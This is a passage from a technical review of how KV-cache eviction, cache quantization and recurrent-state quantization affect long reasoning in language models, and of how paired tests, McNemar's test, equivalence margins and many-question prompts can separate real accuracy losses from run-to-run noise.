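|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 93.9% | 5,300 | 64.2% | 17,000 |
| Random | 87.4% | 7,100 | 61.0% | 18,600 |
| TriAttention | 86.4% | 8,000 | 59.2% | 19,400 |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 9,100 | 49.4% | 21,500 |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 14,200 | 41.8% | 20,100 |

Random eviction did about as well as TriAttention, the strongest existing method, which predicts how much attention each key will receive. In the main comparison of three models, random eviction was significantly better than an existing method in 31 of 60 cases and significantly worse in one. In a fourth model, existing methods were significantly better in three cases, by two to three points.

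Much of the difference between methods came from whether they kept the prompt. When random eviction could also delete the prompt, its MATH-500 score fell from 87.4% to 45.9%. Keeping the prompt raised SnapKV's score from 70.3% to 82.9% and a simple recency rule's score from 24.6% to 84.3%. Losing the prompt probably explains part of the poor performance of StreamingLLM and KNorm in the tests by Liu and colleagues. It does not explain why R-KV did badly and SnapKV did well in those tests, the reverse of their order here, so their ranking remains uncertain.

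Random eviction works partly because reasoning models often restate the facts they are using. Each attention head also holds its own copy of an entry, so an entry evicted from one head can remain in another. After 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, a given head still held about 19% of the entries, but 78% of them remained in at least one of a layer's eight heads.

Wang and colleagues tested how many heads must keep a fact for the model to recall it. They planted facts such as "Let zq = 4729" in reasoning traces and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later. The model recalled the value at most 3% of the time when only one head kept the fact, 60% with two heads, 83% with three, and 99% with all eight.

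A fact that appears only once is much more likely to be lost. When a trace mentioned a passcode once, about 3,600 tokens before the model needed it, the model never recalled it under random eviction but recalled it 84% of the time under R-KV. On AIME, however, R-KV scored 12 points lower than random eviction, so a developer's choice between the two methods would depend on which test they used.

Kai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning*, found that some tokens do matter more than others over long distances. They removed tokens from the cache and measured how much the model's later predictions changed, using KL divergence. Removing tokens with high recent attention mainly affected nearby text, while removing tokens the model had been uncertain about had more effect thousands of tokens later. But they measured this on scientific articles,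 which may repeat key facts less often than reasoning traces do. Their eviction rule also beat an attention-based one on reasoning tasks, but they did not compare it with random eviction that keeps the prompt.

Even random eviction has a hidden drawback, since it lengthened Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces by 34%. In a separate speed test, a server using random eviction generated 1.58 times as many tokens per second as one using a full cache. If the same speedup held on MATH-500, the server would complete only about 1.18 times as many traces per second (1.58 / 1.34).

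### Keeping every token at lower precision

Reducing the cache from 16 bits to 4 usually lowers scores only slightly. *Kitty* (2025) reports almost no loss for Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B at 4 bits, but average losses of 15.2 and 10.2 points at 2 bits with KIVI, a standard method.

The method matters a great deal at 2 bits. Muller and colleagues compared several on Qwen3-4B, averaging three runs:

| Cache | Bits per number | AIME 2024 | AIME trace (tokens) | MATH-500 | MATH-500 trace (tokens) |
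|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 61.1% | 12,477 | 82.6% | 3,857 |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0% | 12,408 | 79.2% | 3,925 |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5% | 12,794 | 77.8% | 3,957 |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0% | 14,794 | 67.5% | 5,021 |

Compressing the memory of earlier tokens with KVQuant lowered the AIME score by 21 points and made MATH-500 traces 30% longer. KVarN used about the same number of bits but left trace lengths almost unchanged. The AIME score also fell with KIVI, but it varied by about seven points between runs, so the drop could be due to chance.

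Muller and colleagues trace most of the harm to a few badly stored entries. Correcting the largest 5% of errors brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than correcting the other 95% did. In the worst entries, rounding had mostly changed the size of a token's key, so KVarN stores an extra scale to preserve that size. *MixKVQ* (2025) likewise argues that one corrupted value can invalidate a chain of reasoning.

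Qwen3-4B lost 3.4 points on MATH-500 when KVarN made its cache about seven times smaller, and 6.5 points when random eviction made it about four times smaller. The two experiments used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good 2-bit storage can do less harm than eviction.

More extreme compression can stop a model from finishing its answer. *LoopVQ* (2026), which stores the cache of earlier tokens with less than one bit per number, warns of this and therefore tracks how many problems cause the model to reach its 32,000-token budget.

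### Models with a recurrent state

Some hybrid models replace much of the KV cache with a recurrent state, the running summary described earlier. Its size stays fixed, but a server needs a separate state for each user, so developers want to compress it. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this compression on several models, including Kimi-Linear-48B. They scored written answers on short and long tasks, allowing up to 65,536 tokens on the long ones.

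| Kimi-Linear state | Six short tasks | Seven long tasks | AIME 2026 | AIME output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 68.4% | 61.5% | 68.3% | 18,900 |
| 8-bit | 67.8% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 27,600 |
| 6-bit | 61.4% | 45.7% | 22.7% | 29,300 |
| 4-bit | 42.2% | 21.6% | 0.0% | 63,400 |

At 4 bits, the model's AIME answers ran nearly to the length limit, and none were correct. The damage also showed in the short-task scores. At 8 bits, however, the average score on the short tasks fell by only 0.6 points, while the AIME score fell by 16.4 points.

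Other models showed the same pattern. With an 8-bit state, Qwen3.8-27B kept its MMLU score of 82.2% but fell from 74.2% to 58.7% on the difficult HMMT mathematics competition. Qwen3.6-35B fell from 77.1% to 5.4% on AIME. Eight-bit storage is therefore much riskier for a recurrent state than for the weights, activations and KV caches that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested.

The software rounds the state again after every token, so errors can build up:

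new error = A × old error + latest rounding error

Here A is the fraction of the old error that remains after the update. If A were always 0.99 and all the rounding errors pointed the same way, the total error would approach 100 times the error from one step, compared with 10 times if A were always 0.9. Real errors partly cancel, but Yao and colleagues found that the parts of the state with the longest memory tended to build up the largest errors.

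Perplexity can miss this damage when the model reads the test text in one pass. When Qwen3.8-27B read 2,048 tokens this way, the software compressed the state only at the end, so the model's predictions matched the original's. The model then predicted 6,144 more tokens of fixed text, and the software rounded the state to 6 bits after each one. The average increase in prediction error was 0.10 over the first 256 of these tokens and 2.10 over the last 256. An increase of 2.10 multiplies perplexity by about eight.

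STEPQuant gives more bits to the parts of the state that retain information longest and adjusts the rounding scale by row and column. With about 6 bits per number, it restored Kimi-Linear's average on the long tasks to 61.5%. With about 4 bits, it kept almost all of Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy. When the weights were also at 4 bits, average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, which hid a 32% increase in output length.

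### What long-input tests can and cannot find

Kimi-Linear with STEPQuant at about 4 bits shows the clearest contrast. It still found 99.5% of the facts hidden in prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same as before compression, and its score on LongBench-E, a set of long-document tasks, fell only from 51.6% to 51.1%. But its AIME score fell from 68.3% to 59.2%.

Eviction can instead do more harm on a long prompt than on a long output. When Hwang and colleagues used SnapKV to remove half of Qwen3-8B's prompt cache, its score on RULER, a long-input benchmark, fell from 79.5% to 70.8% at 16,000 tokens. Halving the cache of generated text lowered another model's MATH-500 score by about one point. This difference can arise because a fact may appear only once in a retrieval test, while a reasoning trace often repeats it.

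Studies of long input also disagree about quantized weights and activations. In *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?*, Red Hat tested quantized Llama 3.1 models on RULER. The models generally kept over 99% of the original accuracy on prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights kept 85%, and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 88%. Red Hat cautions that these figures are noisy because the original models also did poorly at that length.

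*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found that retrieval losses grew with input length, differed between models, and were up to five times larger in some other languages than in English. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because this one defines long input as more than 64,000 tokens, which is also where Red Hat began to see large losses. It also tests "long-form outputs", but these are typically only 250 to 650 tokens long, shorter than the average GSM8K trace of either uncompressed Qwen3 model that Lian and colleagues measured.

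## How can a real loss be told from noise?

A compressed model's score on a long-reasoning test can fall by several points without any real loss of ability, because even the original model rarely gets the same score twice. To tell a real loss from this noise, testers can compare the two models question by question and count how many answers got worse and how many got better. With 30 problems, though, this comparison can confirm only a very large loss. Failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that the models are equally good.

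### Why the same model gets different scores

Reasoning models usually sample their tokens, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, since another year's AIME might suit the model better or worse. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the model's true average for both reasons. For a model that answers a share *p* of *N* problems correctly, it is:

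standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / N )

At 75% accuracy on 30 problems, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 30), or about 8 points. A single problem is worth 3.3 points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range (the highest score minus the lowest), because independent attempts at 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, the AIME gains reported for several newly trained models fell within the spread of scores from the model they were trained from.

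Two runs of the same model can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type and number of graphics processors and on the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two runs of one model at temperature zero reaching the same point in a text. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words, and each continued from a different text, as happens when a compressed model flips a token.

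The table shows the standard deviations for four uncompressed models, each run on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Every run used greedy decoding and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Model | AIME 2024 score (points) | MATH-500 score (points) | Length of an AIME output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 9.2 | 1.0 | 9,200 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.6 | 1.6 | 9,300 |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | 1.7 | 0.8 | 210 |
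| Llama 8B, ordinary | 1.9 | 0.9 | 120 |

The 9-point variation is the largest reported, and the same model varied by only 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH-500. With 32-bit arithmetic, neither reasoning model's AIME score varied, so rounding explains the differences. The ordinary models could write only 2,048 tokens, which partly explains why their output lengths varied less.

Output length needs the same caution as accuracy. If an AIME output varies by 9,200 tokens between runs, the average over 30 problems still varies by about 1,700. A small rise in average length on one greedy run of AIME is therefore weak evidence of token inflation.

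*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences on a single machine. Between two 16-bit number formats, 49% to 100% of outputs differed, depending on the model and test. In one small model, 59 of 100 GSM8K outputs differed, and in 30 of those the two leading tokens were exactly tied where the texts first differed. The changes were often harmless. On a programming test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text only 26% of the time, but its programs passed or failed alike 98% of the time. On GSM8K, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

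These changes occur mainly when the model writes out its answers. When Kübler and colleagues reran an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B with the same command, 328 of its 5,000 answers on a set of hard mathematics problems changed between right and wrong. On the other five benchmarks, most of which use option scoring, only 3 of 20,282 answers changed. Compression also had a larger effect on written answers. With 4-bit weights, 21% of the model's MMLU-Pro answers flipped when it wrote them out, compared with 10% under option scoring. Long outputs can therefore reveal more damage, but they also add more noise.

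### Counting only the answers that changed

Because both models answer the same questions, their scores are not independent. A hard question is likely to defeat both. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend a version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It starts from the two-by-two table used earlier for answer flips:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
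|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 402 | 30 |
| Original model wrong | 15 | 53 |

In this invented example of 500 problems, the score falls from 86.4% to 83.4%. The 455 problems that both models got right or both got wrong add nothing to the difference. The only evidence of whether the loss is real comes from the 30 problems that only the original model got right and the 15 that only the compressed model got right.

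If compression did no harm on average, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of getting at least as many losses as the test found. With *b* losses and *c* gains, it is:

p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of the *b* + *c* that changed. The test is one-sided because it checks only for losses, and exact because it calculates p without approximation. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

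For 30 losses and 15 gains, p is about 0.02, so the net loss is significant. A tester who treated the two scores as independent would get a standard error of 2.3 points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.09, so the same data would seem inconclusive.

Suppose that on a test of 30 problems, a compressed model fails four that the original solved and solves two that the original failed, so its score drops by 6.7 points. If compression were harmless, each of these six changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and the chance of at least four losses would be (15 + 6 + 1) / 64, or 0.34.

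With 30 problems and one attempt at each, a net loss of fewer than five problems can't be significant. Losing four and gaining none gives p = 0.06, and losing five gives p = 0.03. Lian and colleagues measured a fall from 23 to 15 correct AIME answers in Qwen3-4B, but even that isn't conclusive on its own. The p-value could range from 0.004, if the compressed model gained no answers, to 0.07, if it solved all seven problems that the original had missed.

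Since only changed answers show a difference between the original and compressed models, testers can save time by dropping questions whose answers rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. Removing those questions shortened the test by nearly half, and the remaining questions still accounted for 86% to 89% of the answers that changed under two kinds of compression.

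### Harmless changes and real losses

Kübler and colleagues tried the method on changes that should do no harm and on real compression. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
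| 8-bit KV cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |

None of the four harmless changes they tried, which included different software and hardware, gave a significant result.

The two 8-bit rows show why they object to using answer flips alone as evidence of damage. About 9% of answers flipped in each case, but only the compressed cache lowered accuracy. A rule that rejected any model with more than 5% flips would reject both. It would also pass an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that flipped only 4.2% of answers but lost 485 correct answers and gained 362, a highly significant loss. Flips also occur without compression, so there is no natural threshold for harm, but they are still a useful warning that behaviour has changed.

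The smallest loss that the researchers call significant is 0.3 points, in the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit cache. The model lost 453 correct answers and gained 395 out of 20,282. This loss is less certain than the others because the researchers applied three tests, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and counted a loss as significant if any of them was below 0.05. Correcting for three tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017, which none of the three meets.

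The three tests combine benchmarks in different ways:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and treats them as one large test.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the clearest loss and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce one as clear.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark and combines them as −2 × Σ ln(p), which is large when several of them are small.

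The choice between pooling and the max-drop test matters a great deal for long reasoning, because short benchmarks usually have far more questions and can hide a loss on the long ones when pooled. Suppose a compressed model loses 10 AIME answers and gains 2, while on MMLU-Pro it loses 600 and gains 600. The AIME result alone gives p = 0.02. Pooling gives 610 losses and 602 gains, and p rises to about 0.4. The max-drop test would still detect the loss, with p at about 0.03.

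Something other than compression may also cause a significant difference. The 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7% and the original scored 57.2%, but the researchers suspect a software bug because the drop was much smaller in another program. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing how the test software extracted the final answer from the same text.

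The choice of calibration text also adds random variation to scores. Singh compressed four models with both GPTQ and AWQ, using five random samples of calibration text from the same collection, and tested each version on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. Retesting one compressed model would not reveal this variation, so a developer comparing two methods has to repeat the compression as well as the test.

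### More attempts or more problems?

Testers often run a model on each problem many times and average the results. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averages over 32 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems still varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points between seeds. Such averages are much steadier than a single run's score, but every run used the same 30 problems. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, warns that such reruns leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of questions.

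Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions when two models are compared on the same test. Question difficulty strongly affects one model's score, but much of that effect cancels when a tester subtracts one model's score from another's. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the tester treats their scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

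With *K* attempts per problem, the standard error of the difference between two models is:

standard error = √( (D + S / K) / N )

Here *S* is the variance from randomness in the answers, summed over the two models, and *D* is the variance from compression harming some problems more than others. More attempts reduce only the part due to *S*. The table uses invented but plausible values, *S* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.02.

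| Problems | Attempts at each | Outputs per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 16 | 480 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 64 | 1,920 | 2.8 |
| 30 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.6 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 2.1 |

A single attempt at each of 480 problems gives a better estimate than any number of attempts at 30 problems. Repeated attempts are still worthwhile when there are no other suitable problems, as is often the case in competition mathematics.

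Testers can't count repeated attempts at the same problem as separate problems in McNemar's test. If both models gave the same answers in all 16 attempts, four losses and two gains would become 64 and 32, and the p-value would fall from 0.34 to below 0.001, even though the extra attempts added no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average the attempts at each problem and use a permutation test. For each problem, the test randomly decides whether to swap the two models' average scores. It repeats this process many times and counts how often the resulting loss is at least as large as the observed one.

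They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, with 24 attempts at each problem in AIME 2025 and GPQA. An 8-bit cache made no significant difference. Reducing the maximum length of prompt and output from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the AIME score from 64.4% to 52.9%, and the test clearly detected the overall loss.

### How many problems does a test need?

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a loss of a chosen size. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test, with one attempt per problem, it works out as:

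N = 7.85 × (flip rate − loss²) / loss²

If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, detecting a loss of 5 points takes about 310 problems, a loss of 2 points about 1,950, and a loss of 1 point about 7,800. A one-sided test needs about a fifth fewer. Halving the loss roughly quadruples the number of problems needed. More flips also increase that number, because gains and losses that cancel out make the net loss harder to detect.

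Kotawala checked the formula on 40 comparisons between ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Treating the scores as independent would typically have required 2.15 times as many problems. None of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the 80% standard, while every gap above 5 points did. When a gap misses this standard, the test has too few problems to detect a gap of that size reliably, but the two models may still differ.

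The formula assumes that the problems are unrelated. If compression mainly harms one kind of problem, a set of similar problems provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro questions by subject, the number of questions needed to compare one pair of models rose from 432 to 13,621.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

The 30-problem example above gave p = 0.34, but it would be wrong to conclude that compression did no harm. A 90% confidence interval, the range of true losses reasonably consistent with the data, is approximately:

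loss ± 1.645 × √( (flip rate − loss²) / N )

For four losses and two gains, it runs from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 20. The test simply couldn't tell.

To show that two models are equivalent, a tester has to rule out a difference larger than some margin. Singh recommends choosing the margin before the test, such as 2 points, and then running two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 2 points or more and the other to rule out a gain of 2 points or more. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. A tester who picks the margin afterwards can always choose one wide enough to pass.

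| Result | Measured loss (points) | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 problems, 4 losses, 2 gains | 6.7 | −7 to 20 | No | Not shown |
| 500 problems, 30 losses, 15 gains | 3.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 500 problems, 15 losses, 15 gains | 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit cache and attention | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

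The last row shows that a loss can be real and still be small enough to accept.

Singh used the flip rates in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed and original models to calculate how many questions an equivalence test needs. For a margin of 2 points, the typical figures are 749 for GPQA, 1,184 for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU. These are too low, because an equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests and both have to pass. With this many questions, each test has an 80% chance of passing when the models are equal, but the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 40% more questions. GSM8K would need about 1,640, and its test set has 1,319. The original figures are adequate for a developer who only needs to rule out a loss, because that takes just one of the tests.

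Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance, or with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to check the claim. Ten of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's figures, so inadequate reporting was a more common fault than too few questions.

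Long-reasoning tests are much further from the required size. With the invented variances used above, showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 4,700 problems with one attempt each. Even with unlimited attempts at each problem, it would take about 430 problems, or 14 years of AIME papers. A margin of 5 points would be more realistic, since it would take about 70 problems with unlimited attempts.

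Adding more short questions cannot make up for this shortage. It makes the estimate of the loss on short questions more precise, but gives no information about what happens after the model has written thousands of tokens. For example, with an 8-bit recurrent state, Kimi-Linear's average loss on short tasks was well within a 2-point margin, but its loss on AIME was large. A developer who claims equivalence on long reasoning therefore has to set a margin for long problems and test the model on them.

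## Which test designs expose the loss?

The tests most likely to expose the loss have the original and compressed models write long answers to the same problems. They record whether each answer was right, whether the output finished, and how many tokens it used. A tester can also get long outputs by asking many simple questions in one prompt. Good tests exist for long stories and documents too, but hardly anyone has run them on compressed models.

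### A test for each question

A lower score doesn't show why a model lost answers. Each test in this table checks one possible reason.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can the model pick answers that it no longer writes? | Ask the same questions with option scoring and with written answers |
| Does the loss grow with length? | Group the problems by how much the original model writes on them |
| Is an unfinished output slow or stuck? | Let it continue to a larger token budget |
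| Do errors build up in the model's own text? | Compare its predictions on the original's traces with what it writes alone |
| Does length do harm when the questions are easy? | Ask many ordinary questions in one prompt |

Changing the answer format takes the least effort. Wen and colleagues did this and found losses that scoring multiple-choice options had mostly hidden. The written questions should test calculation as well as recall. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), removing 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base cut its GSM8K score from 87.6% to 28.1%, while its score on short factual questions fell more gradually. Reading some outputs also helps. At 70% sparsity, a sample solution contained well-formed arithmetic but skipped a step of the problem. At 95%, the model only repeated pieces of the question.

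To group problems by length, a tester should run the original model several times on each problem, average the output lengths, and then compare the two models on separate runs. If the tester used one run for both steps, the long group would include many problems on which the original happened to produce an unusually long output. Those outputs are often wrong, so the original would score too low on the long group and the compressed model's loss would seem too small. Problems that need longer outputs also tend to be harder. If the test keeps only problems that the original solves nearly every time, the compressed model's failures are unlikely to come from problems that were already too hard.

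A token budget cuts off a model's output but doesn't change the kind of text the model writes before the cutoff, unless the prompt mentions the limit. Testers can therefore save unfinished outputs and continue them later with a larger budget. An output that then reaches the right answer only needed more tokens, while one that repeats itself up to the new limit is stuck. Others finish with a wrong answer, as most did when Nguyen and colleagues quadrupled the budget of a half-pruned model on AIME.

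To compare teacher forcing with free generation, the tester feeds the compressed model correct traces written by the original model and measures the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The compressed model then solves the same problems on its own. If its predictions on the supplied traces are close to the original's but its own solutions fail, small errors are probably building up as it writes. In an intermediate test, the compressed model receives the first quarter, half or three-quarters of a correct trace and completes the rest. If it succeeds only when given most of the solution, the damage probably goes beyond a failure to stop.

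### Five figures to report

Five figures summarize the long outputs:

- accuracy = correct answers / all outputs, with unfinished outputs counted as wrong
- accuracy among finished outputs = correct answers / finished outputs
- budget exhaustion = unfinished outputs / all outputs
- loop rate = outputs with a repetition loop / all outputs
- tokens per solved problem = all tokens written / correct answers

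Lian and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning tokens beside accuracy. Their AIME 2025 results for Qwen3-4B show why it helps to combine the two.

| Weights | Accuracy | Average trace (tokens) | Trace tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.7% | 21,307 | 27,800 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 80.0% | 22,263 | 27,800 |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 50.0% | 24,178 | 48,400 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 20.0% | 30,924 | 154,600 |

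With 3-bit AWQ, the average trace was 45% longer, but the model used 5.6 times as many tokens per solved problem. With round-to-nearest, traces were 13% longer, but tokens per solved problem rose by 74%. These figures are rough because the test had only 30 problems.

The loop rate depends on how the software defines a loop. Alimaskina and colleagues looked for exact repeats of 20 tokens, which misses a model that keeps restating an idea in new words. Lian and colleagues used a second model to convert each reasoning step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted a step as repeated if it closely resembled any other step in the trace. On short programming tasks, many traces from 3-bit Qwen3 models had a larger share of repeated steps than traces from the original models. But this measure tends to rise with length even when nothing is wrong, because each step has more others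 to resemble. Reporting an exact-match rate as well is safer.

### How these figures can mislead

Accuracy among finished outputs can rise while a model gets worse. Suppose a test has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. The original model finishes them all and solves 57 easy and 20 hard problems, so it scores 77%. The compressed model still finishes all the easy problems and solves 57, but it finishes only 10 of the hard ones and solves four. Its overall accuracy falls to 61%, but its accuracy among finished outputs rises to 61 out of 70, or 87%, because that measure leaves out 30 of the hard problems.

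Counting only the outputs that exhaust their budget can also understate the damage. When Nguyen and colleagues removed half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model, the share of AIME outputs that finished rose from 70% to 75%, but accuracy fell from 34.2% to 21.7%.

A low token limit also understates the average output length. If the limit is 16,384 tokens, the software records an output that would have run to 60,000 as 16,384. The compressed model usually has more of these outputs, so the limit lowers its average more than the original's. Reporting the share of outputs that reached the limit makes this visible. If that share is below half, the median is also safer to use than the average.

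The software that extracts answers can cause a different error if it accepts the last number in an unfinished trace, because it may credit a model that never gave an answer. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by requiring a final answer and counting correct answers in unfinished traces separately. The choice of rule still mattered. A stricter one matched their AI judge's verdict on only 84.8% of traces, compared with 96% for the one they adopted. Testers can publish two scores, one that counts only final answers and one that also counts answers found in unfinished traces. A large gap suggests the model has trouble stopping.

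Decoding settings can hide loops without repairing the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested a setting that suppresses repeated word sequences on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 50% sparsity. The share of AIME outputs that finished rose from 32.5% to 79.2%, but accuracy only rose from 24.2% to 25.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the share that finished rose from 37.4% to 80.0%, while accuracy fell from 32.6% to 27.9%, possibly because programs often need to repeat the same text.

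A milder setting, the repetition penalty, lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared. It divides the token's raw score by a number *r* if the score is positive and multiplies it by *r* if it is negative. With *r* at 1.2, a score of 18 becomes 15. Early in a calculation, this can favour a digit that the model has not used yet over the correct one. Lian and colleagues tried values from 1.1 to 1.4 on a quantized Qwen3-4B and found that higher values shortened its AIME traces but often lowered accuracy.

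Decoding settings can also cause loops. For example, a 2-bit Qwen3-32B looped more often with greedy decoding than with sampling. The main comparison should therefore use the settings users will have, with the same values for both models. A second run without repetition controls would show whether those controls were hiding a problem.

### Long outputs from ordinary questions

Competition problems produce long outputs, but they are also hard. A tester can separate length from difficulty by having the model answer many ordinary questions in one output.

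*LongGenBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 to 35 GSM8K problems in one prompt and had the model answer them all in order. It did the same with MMLU and with CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A different benchmark with the same name (Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires very long texts that follow complex instructions. It is less useful here because its tasks have no simple short version for comparison.

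Even uncompressed models can lose many answers this way. LLaMA-3-8B, ChatGLM4-9B and Qwen2-57B each solved 79.6% of GSM8K problems one at a time. With 30 problems per output, they solved 32.5%, 68.8% and 71.2%. To check whether the long prompt caused the drop, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same list of problems but asked for only one answer. It scored 74.3%, close to its usual 75.1%, but scored 55.3% when it had to answer them all.

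Since the original model also does worse with many questions, the tester has to subtract its loss:

extra loss from length = (original − compressed, many questions) − (original − compressed, one question)

Suppose the original model scores 94% on single questions and 90% on many, while the compressed model scores 93% and 78%. The compressed model trails by 1 point on single questions and 12 on many, so the extra loss is 11 points.

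Accuracy fell toward the end of the output in all the models that Liu and colleagues tested, but they had sorted the questions from shortest to longest, so the last ones were probably harder. The order also affected the overall score. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.3% with the shortest questions first, 51.3% with the longest first and 47.3% in the dataset's own order. Shuffling the questions differently in each run would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

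The token budget must also leave room for the answers. Liu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for 30 problems, or about 137 each. That may suit an ordinary model, but a reasoning model would need far more. Uncompressed Qwen3-4B averages 1,139 tokens per GSM8K problem, so 20 problems could produce about 23,000 tokens, slightly more than one of its AIME traces. *Retrospective Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Generation* (2025) reports that output length on LongGenBench grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. A reasoning model might still write less per question when it has 20 to answer, so the tester should record the actual length.

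### What many-question tests show about a compressed cache

Jana, Nishad and Singh (2026), in *Moment-KV*, used this kind of test on models with a compressed KV cache. Their citation for LongGenBench names a different paper, but the test they describe is the one by Liu and colleagues. They propose a new eviction rule that keeps the whole prompt and gives each generated token *i* a running score:

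score at step t = α × score at step t − 1 + attention that token *i* receives at step t

When the cache is full, the software deletes the token with the lowest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old attention fades. With α at 0.98, attention from 100 steps ago still counts for about 13% of its original value, so an important token can stay in the cache through a period when it receives little or no attention.

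The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with room for 512 generated tokens. The longer GSM8K version has 60 problems in each prompt. SCOPE is another method that keeps the whole prompt.

| Cache | GSM8K, 4,000-token outputs | GSM8K, 8,000-token outputs | CommonsenseQA, 4,000 | CommonsenseQA, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.2% | 44.5% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| Moment-KV | 50.4% | 35.6% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
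| StreamingLLM | 44.5% | 33.9% | 71.8% | 64.3% |
| SCOPE | 48.7% | 27.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% |
| H2O | 38.8% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 47.2% |

On GSM8K, every method lost more in the longer outputs. Moment-KV's loss grew from 2.8 points to 8.9, and SCOPE's from 4.5 to 16.7. The problems were of the same kind, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the increase. On CommonsenseQA, three of the four methods stayed within about two points of the full cache at both lengths. A test with a long list of multiple-choice questions could therefore miss the damage, even though its output is long.

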